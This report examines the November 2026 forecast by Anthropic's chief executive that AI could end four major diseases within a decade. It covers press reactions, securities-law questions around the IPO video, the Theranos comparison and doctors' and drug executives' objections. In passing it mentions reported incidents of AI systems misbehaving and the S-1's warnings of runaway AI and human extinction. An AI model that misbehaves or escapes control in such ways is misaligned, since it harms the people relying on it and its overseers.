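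The ten years had probably not started by mid-2026. Amodei (2026) wrote that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends driving AI progress lasted "only a year or two longer", which suggests it would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

In the September essay he also called for AI companies to slow down, because he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is consistent with what he wrote in January, that the 2024 essay described a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed". A delay of one to two years from his June estimate would put powerful AI between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but he still wrote in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years".

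Both can be true if AI's recent acceleration makes up for the delay, or if AI that falls short of his definition is already speeding up medicine. Otherwise, if powerful AI arrived in mid-2028 and began work that day, the treatment in the worked example would finish its trials in about November 2036, leaving no time to give it to anyone before the decade ends.

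## How did the press and the public receive the claim?

Most published reactions were sceptical, and many were mocking. The forecast spread through a short clip on the social network X, and by 12 November news outlets in at least six countries had covered it, some by rewriting other outlets' reports. Friendlier commentators praised Amodei's argument about safety or shared his general hopes for AI, but they didn't defend the ten-year timeline.

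### The clip on X

An X user called NIK posted the clip on 10 November, the day Anthropic released the video. NIK wrote in the caption that Amodei predicted the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years" and added "ACCELERATE", a slogan of people who want faster AI development. By 12 November the post had 2.45 million views, 13,300 likes and 1,290 replies. These figures come from Marcus (2026), who collected reactions in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies.

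NIK's caption left out "I think" and replaced "relics of the past" with "cured", but it was still roughly fair to Amodei, since "cured" is arguably the weaker claim. The condition "if we do this right" was already missing from the clip. People who replied that nobody could cure all four diseases in ten years were therefore rejecting a claim no bolder than Amodei's own.

Critics spread the clip further by reposting it with their own comments. The virologist Angela Rasmussen joked about testing for every disease on earth with a single drop of blood, an allusion to Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. Her post got 16,200 likes, more than NIK's, from about a ninth as many views. Geoff Shullenberger, a magazine editor, made the same comparison and got 8,880 likes from 123,000 views. The two critics received six or seven likes per hundred views, while NIK received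 about one per two hundred. This may be because people on X preferred the mockery to the forecast, because jokes tend to get more likes than news, or because people who follow a critic are more likely to agree with her.

Critics were especially scornful of the prediction about mental illness. The journalist John Cassidy remarked drily that, "in other news", AI would cure it within a decade. The writer Alheli Picazo answered that mental illness doesn't work that way, and Marcus called this part of the forecast "absolute fantasy". He was more measured about cancer, saying that it was more than one disease and would take longer than a decade to eradicate.

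None of these numbers measures public opinion. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the total includes people who scrolled past and repeat views by the same person. Marcus also chose the replies he liked best, and he already thought the forecast was ludicrous. Finding out how many people believed Amodei would require polling a representative sample. Amodei's remark in August that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive was an impression, not a poll result.

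### The news reports

The American news site Business Insider was the first to collect doctors' reactions, which Truman Dickerson published on 11 November along with a biotech executive's. Constantin noted his article a day later in The Next Web, a European technology outlet. She led her article with Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, who had replied on X that ten years was impossible. His reply soon reached Chinese readers too.

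In South Korea, 박 also relied on Business Insider on 12 November, but wrote about the company rather than the doctors. He reported that Anthropic had been buying biotech start-ups, had begun its own search for new drugs and had opened a laboratory in San Francisco. Unlike the video's chapter titles, these details connect the forecast to Anthropic's own work.

Ramesh (2026) covered this in more detail in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, an article for The American Bazaar, a publication for Indian Americans. She cited a company update from 27 October, in which Anthropic said it had research partnerships with six organisations developing medicines. Some of its work was on rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy, and most of it had not reached human testing. These details are more useful for judging the forecast than any of the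 jokes, because a treatment untested in people in late 2026 still had every phase of its trials ahead, and muscular dystrophy is not one of Amodei's four diseases.

The two Chinese reports differed as much as reports from different countries did. On 11 November, 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the forecast neutrally, alongside Amodei's earlier statements. It quoted no critics and mentioned that Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, also thought AI might help defeat cancer within the lifetime of people alive today. A day later, Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026) reproduced a report by the financial news agency Cailian Press that quoted Lauterbach and an American doctor. It carried two hashtags, one for the forecast and one for the accusation that Amodei was hyping his company. The doctors' replies had spread in the meantime, so the difference probably reflects timing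 more than any Chinese view of AI.

Sina also moved Amodei's condition in its opening paraphrase, writing that widespread illnesses such as cancer might disappear within ten years if people used AI properly. This is the generous reading of his remarks, though Sina then quoted both of his sentences in full.

Indian coverage began on 11 November. In the Hindi daily Jagran, *कैंसर जैसी लाइलाज बीमारियां* (2026) presented the forecast as a "big claim" that even incurable diseases would soon be in the past. In *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Shrivastav contrasted it with drug companies' caution and grouped Amodei with other technology leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has spoken of cures for all illnesses within the next decade.

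Shrivastav's strongest quotation came from Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who he wrote had dismissed "these projections" as "complete BS". According to Ramesh, however, Leiden was talking to The Wall Street Journal about a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. That claim covers far more diseases and has a shorter deadline, so the quotation doesn't show what Leiden thinks of Amodei's prediction, though he may well think no better of it.

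The longest chain of copying ended in Ukraine. India Today reported the forecast, the Ukrainian site itechua relayed that report, and on 12 November InternetUA republished itechua's version as *Глава Anthropic заявив, що ШІ може допомогти перемогти рак і хворобу Альцгеймера* (2026). This version described the video as an "event" and said only that Amodei thought AI might help people overcome the four diseases, a milder claim than the one he had made. It sensibly called that claim an ambitious assumption and not a confirmed scientific result.

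Two Spanish-language outlets covered the prediction quite differently on 12 November. *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), in the medical news outlet Redacción Médica, openly mocked it. The headline had scientists answering Amodei with a joking brush-off, roughly "lady, let go of my arm". *Serán cosa del pasado* (2026), from RT en Español, the Spanish service of Russia's state broadcaster, called the prediction striking and gave prominence to Amodei's other point, that the company which controls the risks of AI will win society's trust.

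American outlets were still using the forecast weeks later. *He Hears Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's* (Terzo, 2026), a personal-finance article of 15 November, centres on a sceptical 71-year-old man having chemotherapy. For someone already ill, coverage under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, matters more than what medicine can do in 2036. The man might get a place in a trial of an AI-designed drug, but Medicare may cover the trial without paying for the drug itself.

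MIT Technology Review had judged the claims "doubtful" on their face by early December, according to *Relics of the Past, Less Than a Decade, Terms and Conditions Apply* (2026), an article on the satirical site Barlark. The site credits the article to one of Anthropic's Claude models. The article concludes that Amodei "may be right", but that a timeline is "easy to state and slow to check".

### How the headlines changed the claim

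The table compares the claims headline writers attributed to Amodei. Words in quotation marks are from English headlines, and the rest is translated or paraphrased.

| Source | Country | Date | Claim in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | United States | 12 November | A "promise" that AI "will eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's |
| Redacción Médica | Spain | 12 November | A promise that AI will cure cancer |
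| Jagran | India | 11 November | Diseases like cancer will be a thing of the past |
| 박 | South Korea | 12 November | Cancer and Alzheimer's will be relics of the past |
| 凤凰网 | China | 11 November | Cancer, heart disease and others may become history |
| Sina | China | 12 November | AI may conquer cancer, heart disease and mental illness |
| Ramesh | United States | 12 November | AI "could help cure major diseases" |
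| Terzo | United States | 15 November | AI "could cure cancer and Alzheimer's" |
| InternetUA | Ukraine | 12 November | AI may help defeat cancer and Alzheimer's |

None of these headlines includes "I think" or "if we do this right". The two most mocking outlets called the prediction a promise, which makes Amodei sound more committed than he was. He was partly responsible for the word, since he had written in August that AI companies had yet to deliver on their "big promises". The more neutral writers mostly weakened the claim by replacing "will" with "could" or "may". They may have meant this as shorthand for "I think", but "I think this will happen" is a forecast that can fail, while "this could happen" is hardly a forecast.

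The softer wording also hid Amodei's shift from "could" to "will". In September, Mion wrote in a headline that AI "could cure most major diseases within next decade", which was accurate because Amodei had then said only that it could happen. Ramesh's November headline was almost the same, so a reader who saw only those two would have concluded that Amodei was repeating himself.

### Safety, miracles and trust

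Amodei had claimed that the company that handles the risks well will earn the trust it needs to deliver the benefits. Both supporters and critics doubted this. Reece, who liked the argument, thought the gloomy warnings undermined trust. Picazo wrote that the more fantastical the promises, the stronger the case against trusting the people who make them. TechSpot thought that after so many incidents of AI systems misbehaving, society probably wouldn't trust Anthropic even if it did cure cancer.

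If Reece and Picazo are both right, Amodei is in an awkward position, because his pitch combines a warning with the promise of a miracle. The philosopher Megan Fritts objected to this combination in a post that Marcus reprinted. She compared Amodei and his peers to cult leaders who preach doomsday and healing at the same time, and said the approach had worked.

Fritts thought that claiming AI is both very dangerous and very useful wins followers whatever the facts are. Amodei could fairly reply that a technology can be both, but that answers only a charge of inconsistency. Answering Fritts would take evidence for both the danger and the usefulness.

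In Britain, d'Ancona (2026) used the same comparison on 25 November in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, an essay for The New World. He mainly criticised the company's reputation for virtue. He acknowledged that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of citizens, and had held back a model it considered dangerous, but he still saw the company's story as one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". He also wrote that, according to Amodei, people already live in the "compressed 21st century", although in Amodei's 2024 essay that period begins only once powerful AI exists.

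People bought the shares despite the mockery. The shares began trading at $111.50, d'Ancona reports, about a third above the $83 offering price. Investors may have bought for reasons other than the forecast, since the company's revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

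## What difference does it make that the claim was made to investors?

Amodei made his forecast while Anthropic was selling shares, so American securities law applies to it and buyers could in principle sue over it. They would have to show that it was false or misleading when he made it, and could not win just because cancer still exists in 2036. Because he was addressing investors, several critics also compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, the convicted founder of Theranos. The comparison fails as an accusation of fraud, but the critics are right that investors had few ways to check what he told them.

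### How a video becomes a written offer

A company that sells shares to the American public must give buyers a prospectus. Anthropic's makes up most of the registration statement, or S-1, that it filed in October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricts what else a company can put in writing to sell its shares, and it treats a recording as writing. Amodei's talk would have counted as speech if he had given it live, even over a video link, but Anthropic recorded it, so the video counts as a "free writing prospectus", a written offer made outside the official prospectus. Such an offer may add to the registration statement but must not conflict with it.

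Lawyers could argue about whether the forecast conflicts with the founders' letter, since the forecast is much stronger. But the letter contains what seven people were prepared to say together, and Amodei can hold a bolder view of his own without contradicting it.

Under the same rules, a company selling shares for the first time must file a recorded roadshow with the SEC unless it lets anyone watch a version of it. That is probably why Anthropic put the video on a public website.

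### Who might have to pay

Buyers could use three main laws, which differ in how much they would have to prove.

| Law | What it covers | Who could be liable | What protects them | Last date for a buyer to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933, section 11 | The registration statement, including the founders' letter | Anthropic, its directors, the banks | For Anthropic, almost nothing; for the others, proof that they checked carefully | November 2029 |
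| Securities Act of 1933, section 12(a)(2) | Offers to sell, including the video | Whoever sold the shares or sought buyers for them | Proof that they took reasonable care | November 2029 |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares | Whoever made the statement | The buyer must prove intent to deceive, or recklessness | November 2031 |

Section 12(a)(2) fits the video best. A buyer who won could return the shares and recover the price with interest. Anthropic and the banks that sold the shares to investors count as sellers under it. Amodei might too, if a court found that he had persuaded people to buy partly for his own financial benefit or the company's. He had money at stake. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Forbes estimates that his fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7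 billion on the first day of trading. He and the other founders have said they will give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though nothing obliges them to.

Anthropic can be liable under section 11 even for an honest mistake, which may be one reason the founders' letter is more careful than the video. Another may simply be that people write more carefully than they speak.

The last column shows that all of these claims will expire at least five years before the ten-year forecast ends in November 2036, so buyers cannot wait to see whether the diseases disappear and then sue. Any case would have to be about what Amodei knew and believed in November 2026.

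### How courts treat forecasts and opinions

In 1995, Congress limited private lawsuits over companies' forward-looking statements. A company is generally protected if it attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast, or if the buyer can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But this protection covers only companies that already file regular public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that investors can't compare a new company's forecasts with earlier ones, and its owners have the most to gain from exaggerating at that point. Amodei's prediction might be protected if it appeared in a later annual report and a court accepted that a forecast about disease was also about Anthropic's plans.

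Judges have also developed their own protections, which do apply to a first sale of shares. Under one of them, specific warnings can stop an optimistic forecast from being misleading. In 1993, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. In the prospectus, the owners had said they believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but they had also given detailed reasons why it might not. The judges said that the warnings had to be about that forecast and that a blanket disclaimer would not have been enough.

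Courts also dismiss legal claims over vague optimism, often called puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Amodei's "age of miracles" could well count as puffery. His "less than a decade" prediction is harder to dismiss this way, because he named four diseases and gave a deadline.

The words "I think" bring in the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it left two main ways for an opinion to get a company into trouble:

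- The speaker does not really hold the opinion, or supports it with a false fact.
- The speaker leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having asked a lawyer.

*Omnicare* was about section 11, but lower courts have used its reasoning under the other two laws. A federal appeals court did so in 2016 in a case about the drug company Sanofi. Its executives had said they were optimistic that American regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis drug by a certain date, but had not mentioned that the regulators had criticised the design of the drug's trials. The regulators at first rejected the drug and investors lost money, but the court sided with Sanofi. It reasoned that the optimism did not conflict with the criticism,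 and that sophisticated investors know regulators and drug companies argue about such things.

### What this means for "I think, less than a decade"

Amodei was giving an opinion, so a court would first ask whether he believed it. He had published similar forecasts for two years, for audiences he was not asking to buy anything, which is fairly good evidence that he believed this one.

It is less clear what an investor could assume about Amodei's reasons. Someone watching a scientist speak in a prepared video might suppose that he, or somebody at the company, had checked the ten-year deadline against the time that trials take. If Anthropic had a private analysis showing that the deadline was impossible, withholding it could make the forecast misleading, but no such analysis has come to light. Amodei had also publicly admitted in the 2024 essay that he had no rigorous method, and the usual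 length of a drug trial is public knowledge.

A buyer would also have to show that the forecast mattered to a reasonable investor. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) would help, since it described curing disease as the company's plan for keeping up its growth. But Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI and read the filing closely, listed ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and none was about medicine. He thought the core of the business plan was using AI to build better AI.

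### Medicine in the registration statement

The founders hedged their medical claims in other ways besides using the word "potentially". In the passages that Turner reprinted, they introduced the sentence about curing ancient diseases with "we believe", and they claimed only possible future uses for the molecular machine that Claude helped to discover. So readers of the filing learned that cures were a hope and that the company's best example was a long way from a treatment.

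Warnings also take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The ones that made headlines were about AI causing harm, including human extinction. But warnings about rogue AI would do little to protect a forecast about Alzheimer's, because judges look for warnings about the forecast itself. The legal notice on Anthropic's offering page would likewise help only as far as it deals with medicine. The word "potentially" in the founders' letter is closer to what a court would want, though it is only one word, and the video gives a deadline that the letter doesn't.

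The SEC's involvement gave buyers no assurance either. Anthropic stated on the cover of the filing, as companies must, that the SEC had not judged whether the prospectus was accurate or adequate.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists Amodei's own reputation among its risks. By that reasoning, a forecast that scientists mock does shareholders a little harm even if nobody sues.

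### The comparison with Theranos

Marcus wrote that Amodei's medical promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Rasmussen, Shullenberger and Picazo made the same comparison, mostly as a joke or an impression. The journalist Charlotte Alter turned it into an argument. She asked why it was fraud for Holmes to say that Theranos could test blood but not for Amodei to say that AI can cure cancer, since both seemed to mean only that it might be possible one day.

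Holmes misled investors about what her technology could already do, not what it might do one day. McGill OSS's *Theranos 2.0 Raises Some Familiar Questions* recounts that Theranos promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, and that its machines were already in Walgreens pharmacies, where some patients got wrong results. Holmes led investors to believe that Theranos's own devices could run these tests, when the company was running many of them on other manufacturers' machines. She also gave investors reports with the logos of Pfizer and another drug company, neither of which had approved them. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, though not patients, and a judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months in prison.

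These claims described what the company's technology and business already did. They were false when she made them, and she was in a position to know it. Amodei forecast what AI in general will do, including AI that other companies build, and nobody can yet show that he is wrong. His company also has a working product that brings in billions of dollars, while Theranos had almost no revenue.

A forecast can still be fraudulent. Prosecutors also accused Holmes of defrauding investors by telling them that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014 when she knew it would take in very little. A similar case against Amodei would need evidence that he doesn't believe his own prediction, and his critics have not offered any.

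The comparison would better fit Anthropic's claims about what Claude has already done. The founders told investors that they had "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude", though scientists were already arguing about the best-known of these discoveries. A scientific dispute isn't a sign of dishonesty, but a statement about a past discovery can already be false and can be checked now.

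The remaining criticism is still uncomfortable for Amodei. He asked people for money based partly on a medical promise that most could not evaluate, and he gave them a date without showing how he got it. Buyers had to rely on his standing as a scientist and founder, as Theranos's investors relied on Holmes's. That can be a bad way to sell shares even when the seller is sincere.

The biotech executive Rami Elghandour went further, saying the pitch smelled of desperation. Anthropic's finances only partly support this. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but its commitments to buy computing power came to roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. So Anthropic was not short of money in November, but it needed far more, which gave it a motive to make its future sound as grand as possible. That motive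 is a reason to examine the forecast closely, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

### The result of the sale

Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, so it increased the number to 980 million and sold them at $83 each, bringing in $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion went to the company, before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders. Huamani reports that it was the largest public offering ever. Trading began on 19 November, and Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day.

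This does not show that investors believed the four diseases would be gone by 2036, because they had other good reasons to buy. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, attributed the high price to demand for the Claude models and for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Altoona Mirror's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) described it as a sign of general enthusiasm for AI shares. Private investors had already valued the company at $965 billion in May, six months before the video, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Some buyers probably just hoped to sell at a higher price within days.

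An investor could believe that AI will end cancer and still avoid Anthropic's shares, because drug companies or a rival AI company might make most of the money. Others could think the forecast absurd but buy the shares because they expect businesses to keep paying for software.

The share price could have been better evidence if the shares had already been trading when the video came out. A sudden jump would have suggested that something in it impressed people. The nearest substitute was prediction markets, where people were betting on Anthropic's value before the listing. Mowshowitz reports that the value implied by those bets fell by about 4% after the company's third-quarter revenue figures. Even a jump in those markets on 10 November would have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced the price range and the size of the sale on the same day.

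## What did doctors, scientists and drug-company leaders object to?

Almost every doctor, scientist and drug-company leader who commented publicly thought ten years was too short, though most expect AI to help medicine. They argued that new treatments have to go through human trials, that people know too little about the body, and that cancer and mental illness are each many different conditions. The most awkward critic for Amodei was Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis. He has also sat on Anthropic's board since April 2026, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026).

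### Objections from before the video

Drug executives were already playing down such forecasts when the video came out. The Wall Street Journal had reported their views a few days earlier, and 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026) summarised them on 5 November. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, thought it might be a little early to say that AI would cure cancer, because diseases and biology are complicated. George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said AI would not shorten 15 years to five.

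Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, made his "complete BS" remark in the same interviews, so he cannot have been responding to the video, but he may still have been responding to Amodei. *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese finance site 金融界, links the remark to Amodei's September forecast, whereas 东方财富网 supports the version about curing 90% of diseases.

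Leiden also said that Vertex had about 50 AI companies analyse its data on 10,000 chemical compounds, and that none of them came up with a working drug. He concluded that AI does not work on its own. Few other critics had tried anything similar, but it is hard to know how much this test shows, because the two summaries don't give its date, the diseases involved or what the companies had to do. The companies may have failed because none of the compounds could have become a good drug. Amodei's forecast also depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the companies tried.

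*Vertex's executive chairman*, Leiden's (2026) essay for Fortune on 22 November, gave a more useful account of why drugs fail. More than 90% of drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. When Vertex looked into why, it found that its scientists could usually make a drug that hit its target, the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on, but they had chosen the wrong target. The company then limited itself to targets that genetic evidence or existing drugs had shown to matter, and its success rate in trials rose above 70%.

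This is a problem for the part of Amodei's argument that relies on running many copies of an AI, because a million copies could design excellent drugs for the wrong targets. But he also expects AI to find better targets, and if Leiden is right, AI could help most there. Vertex is best known for treating cystic fibrosis, which comes from faults in a single gene, so its scientists had a clearer place to start than most cases of cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's offer.

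### Human trials

On 11 November, the journalist Meg Tirrell posted Amodei's prediction on X and asked people in biology what they thought. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, replied that it would be amazing but was "not likely". In his reply, which Marcus reproduced, he called randomised human proof "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest and holds up the rest.

Others made the same point more bluntly. Rod Wong, a physician and biotech investor, asked whether someone could send Amodei a Gantt chart, a bar chart showing which steps in a project must wait for others. Wong is optimistic about AI and expects drug development to get much faster, but he listed required steps, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with regulators. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing precision cancer treatments, wrote that a drug entering trials now would reach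 patients in the 2030s.

The critics gave different figures for how long trials take. Rich Law, who also replied on X, said five to eight years. MIT Technology Review said seven and concluded that curing humanity's ills in under a decade was impossible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because seven years of trials would leave about three years to find the treatments. On Law's figures, a drug that succeeded at the first attempt could meet the deadline if it entered trials by November 2028, if trials took eight years, or by November 2031, if they took five.

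Anthropic's own plans show how tight the schedule is. In October the company bought Mithril Medicine, a biotech firm whose one full-time employee had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He took a possible treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from an idea to tests in mice in less than 18 months, which is impressively fast. But 刘 (2026) reported in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* that Anthropic expects human trials of the first such treatment to begin in late 2028 at the earliest. Seven years of trials would then end in late 2035, about a year before the deadline.

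Amodei had already replied to this kind of objection in his June essay on AI policy, where he predicted "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and asked regulators to be ready to move quickly on them. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, disagreed in an August 2026 article for Transformer, *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*. She argued that researchers have to wait five years to find out whether patients stay free of cancer for that long, however good the drug is.

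Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints. Transformer pointed out that AI could help find reliable ones, but it would need data from human trials, which run at today's pace. Records of past trials may supply some of that data, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Narasimhan said that if researchers could predict very reliably how a drug would behave in people, regulators might ask for less testing, and AI could then speed up development a great deal. He and Amodei agree on what would shorten trials but disagree about how soon anyone could make predictions that good.

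### How little biologists know

In the same reply, Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page". Law wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Narasimhan told the Financial Times that people understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body (Stenlund, 2026, *Novartis vd*). He said AI learns computer code and language much better because people understand far more about them.

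Nobody could measure these percentages without knowing how much there is to know, so they are best taken to mean "very little". The argument is easier to judge from AI's success with proteins. In 2021, Google DeepMind released its AlphaFold system's predictions of the shape of almost every protein in the human body. The system could learn to do this because biologists had spent decades measuring proteins and putting the results in a public database, in a standard format. Transformer noted that no such database exists for cancer.

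Some of the missing data are also hard to collect. Researchers usually have to kill a cell to find out what is inside it, so they can't watch the same tumour cell become resistant to a drug. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gave the example of a treatment meant to make primates live longer, which takes a primate's lifetime to test however many computers the researchers have. Old records may not fill the gap either. The chemist Derek Lowe wrote that the industry has piles of data but doesn't know how to clean them up, or whether that is possible.

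Amodei could reasonably answer that doctors have often treated diseases they didn't understand. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and scientists still argue about how it works. So the share of biology that people understand doesn't limit the share of diseases they can treat. But discoveries like that depend partly on luck, so a forecast with a deadline can't rely on them.

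His second answer is that AI can help collect the missing data. Some companies already do this. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at the firm Playground Global, said he now favours companies that work where no good dataset exists and have found a new way to build one. This fits Amodei's view that new measuring tools come first and cures follow. But building a dataset adds a step before drug discovery can begin, which uses up part of the ten years.

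Later results have weakened one version of the objection. In a March 2026 podcast, Ricks said that general AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they learn from human language (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He preferred narrow models, each built for a single kind of prediction. By October, drug companies were getting useful results from Claude, a general model. 刘 reports that Divergence Labs used it for about a month to generate 35,000 candidate designs for antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. Another company, BigHat Biosciences, designed and tested 1,010 variants of its molecules in about ten weeks, and some of the improved antibodies bound their targets several times more strongly.

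Ricks's broader point is better supported. He said that predicting a protein's structure is one of perhaps a thousand kinds of problem that drug developers face. Strong binding is likewise only one of the things a drug needs, and 刘 cautioned that such results don't yet show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in people.

### Many cancers and many mental illnesses

Marcus was right that cancer is not a single disease. Doctors use the word for over 200 diseases, which differ in the cells they affect and the genetic faults that cause them. Even a single tumour contains cells with different mutations, so a drug may kill most of them but leave a few it can't harm.

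This is a stronger argument against a single cure than against Amodei's forecast, since he never said that one drug would end cancer. Some treatments also work across many cancers. Since 2017, American regulators have approved several drugs for any solid tumour with a particular genetic feature, wherever in the body it began. And if cancer does need 200 separate cures, a very large number of AI systems would be well suited to working on them all at once.

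Testing the treatments raises the same difficulty. Each treatment needs its own trials, with willing patients who have the right disease. A rare cancer may have only a few hundred new patients a year in a whole country. AI can do the work of many more researchers without increasing the number of patients, so the rarest cancers would probably be the last to be eliminated, as Amodei himself expected in 2024.

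Critics said much less about why mental illness can't be cured in ten years, and most treated it as obvious. The best version of their argument is that two people with the same diagnosis, such as depression, may be ill for different reasons. One may have a strong family history, while another has lost a child or lives with a violent partner. A drug can't remove those circumstances, and new ones will keep making people ill.

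Medicine has, however, almost eliminated at least one mental illness. In the early twentieth century, asylums held many patients with general paresis, a fatal illness that causes delusions and dementia. It was a late stage of syphilis, and it almost disappeared after penicillin arrived in the 1940s. So one cure can end a mental illness that has a single cause. Psychiatrists have found no such cause for most depression or schizophrenia, and for Amodei to be right, AI would have to find many within a few years.

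None of the posts that Marcus collected dealt with heart disease on its own, even though it kills more people than cancer does.

### Progress without cures by 2036

Several of the critics are enthusiastic about AI. Eric Topol, a cardiologist known for his research on AI in medicine, responded the day the video came out. He wrote that he was very optimistic about AI's effect on health and wished the forecast would come true, but that curing all these diseases in ten years was "impossible". The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, published in August, describes him as a self-declared "superfan" of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

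Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, took the same view, according to *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026). "Impossible" is a much stronger claim than Ricks's "not likely". It is easy to defend on the strictest reading of "relics", but harder if Amodei meant only that good cures would exist, because Topol and Lauterbach would then have to rule out every surprise that much better AI might bring.

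Narasimhan gave the most detailed alternative. According to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026), he thinks it will take ten years just to cut drug development time from 12 years to eight. AI already helps Novartis most before human testing, where it could save up to two of the usual four years. The other two would have to come from the next eight years, which are mostly trials. Narasimhan also hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will succeed, compared with 8% now. That would increase the number of successful drugs by half, but about seven in eight drugs entering trials would still fail.

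| Critic | Role | What he expects or hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Ricks | Chief executive, Eli Lilly | Steady, incremental progress |
| Rich Law | Critic on X | A few better drugs, slightly sooner |
| Rod Wong | Physician and biotech investor | Much faster development, with the same steps |
| Nicolas Kirchuk | Chief executive of a cancer company | Advanced cancer becomes a chronic disease |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive, Novartis; Anthropic director | Eight years per drug and 12% success within a decade |
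| Chris Boshoff | Chief scientific officer, Pfizer | Twice as many drugs succeeding in late-stage trials |

Boshoff told MIT Technology Review that Pfizer already uses AI "for everything", including summarizing thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. But he said of drug development, "This isn't solved in a day by AI", and described AI as creeping into the company's daily work. He was describing Pfizer's work and may not have been answering Amodei.

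Kirchuk, whose hope is the most ambitious in the table, thinks it realistic that people will live with advanced cancer as they now live with HIV. That would save a huge number of lives, but it would control cancer rather than cure it, and more people would have cancer at any one time. Even this might take more than ten years. HIV is a single virus, and the drug combinations that made it controllable arrived in 1996, 13 years after its discovery.

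On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that progress against many diseases had been too slow and that a good idea could take decades to become a treatment. His critics would mostly agree. A fall from 12 years to eight is a big improvement by drug-industry standards, but he probably sees it as a failure to take AI seriously.

### The effects of the promise

Bell worried that if companies take millions or billions of dollars to cure all disease and the cures don't come, people could stop trusting AI even where it works. He told Transformer that the companies could be "poisoning the well". His own investments would suffer if that happened.

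Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, was concerned about the pace of AI development. She carries a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, but she wrote that she would wait a little longer for a cure if that let people approach AI more carefully. Amodei has also called for a slower pace, so they may not disagree much, though setting a fixed deadline in a sales video encourages hurry.

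### What each side has at stake

Drug executives know more about trials than almost anyone, but they also have businesses to protect. IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026) listed Lilly's fields as heart and metabolic disease, cancer, immunology and neuroscience, which cover most of the diseases in Amodei's prediction. Anthropic's drug projects also make it a competitor. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks smaller companies that specialise in AI drug discovery have only a short time to show that they offer something the big AI labs can't build or buy.

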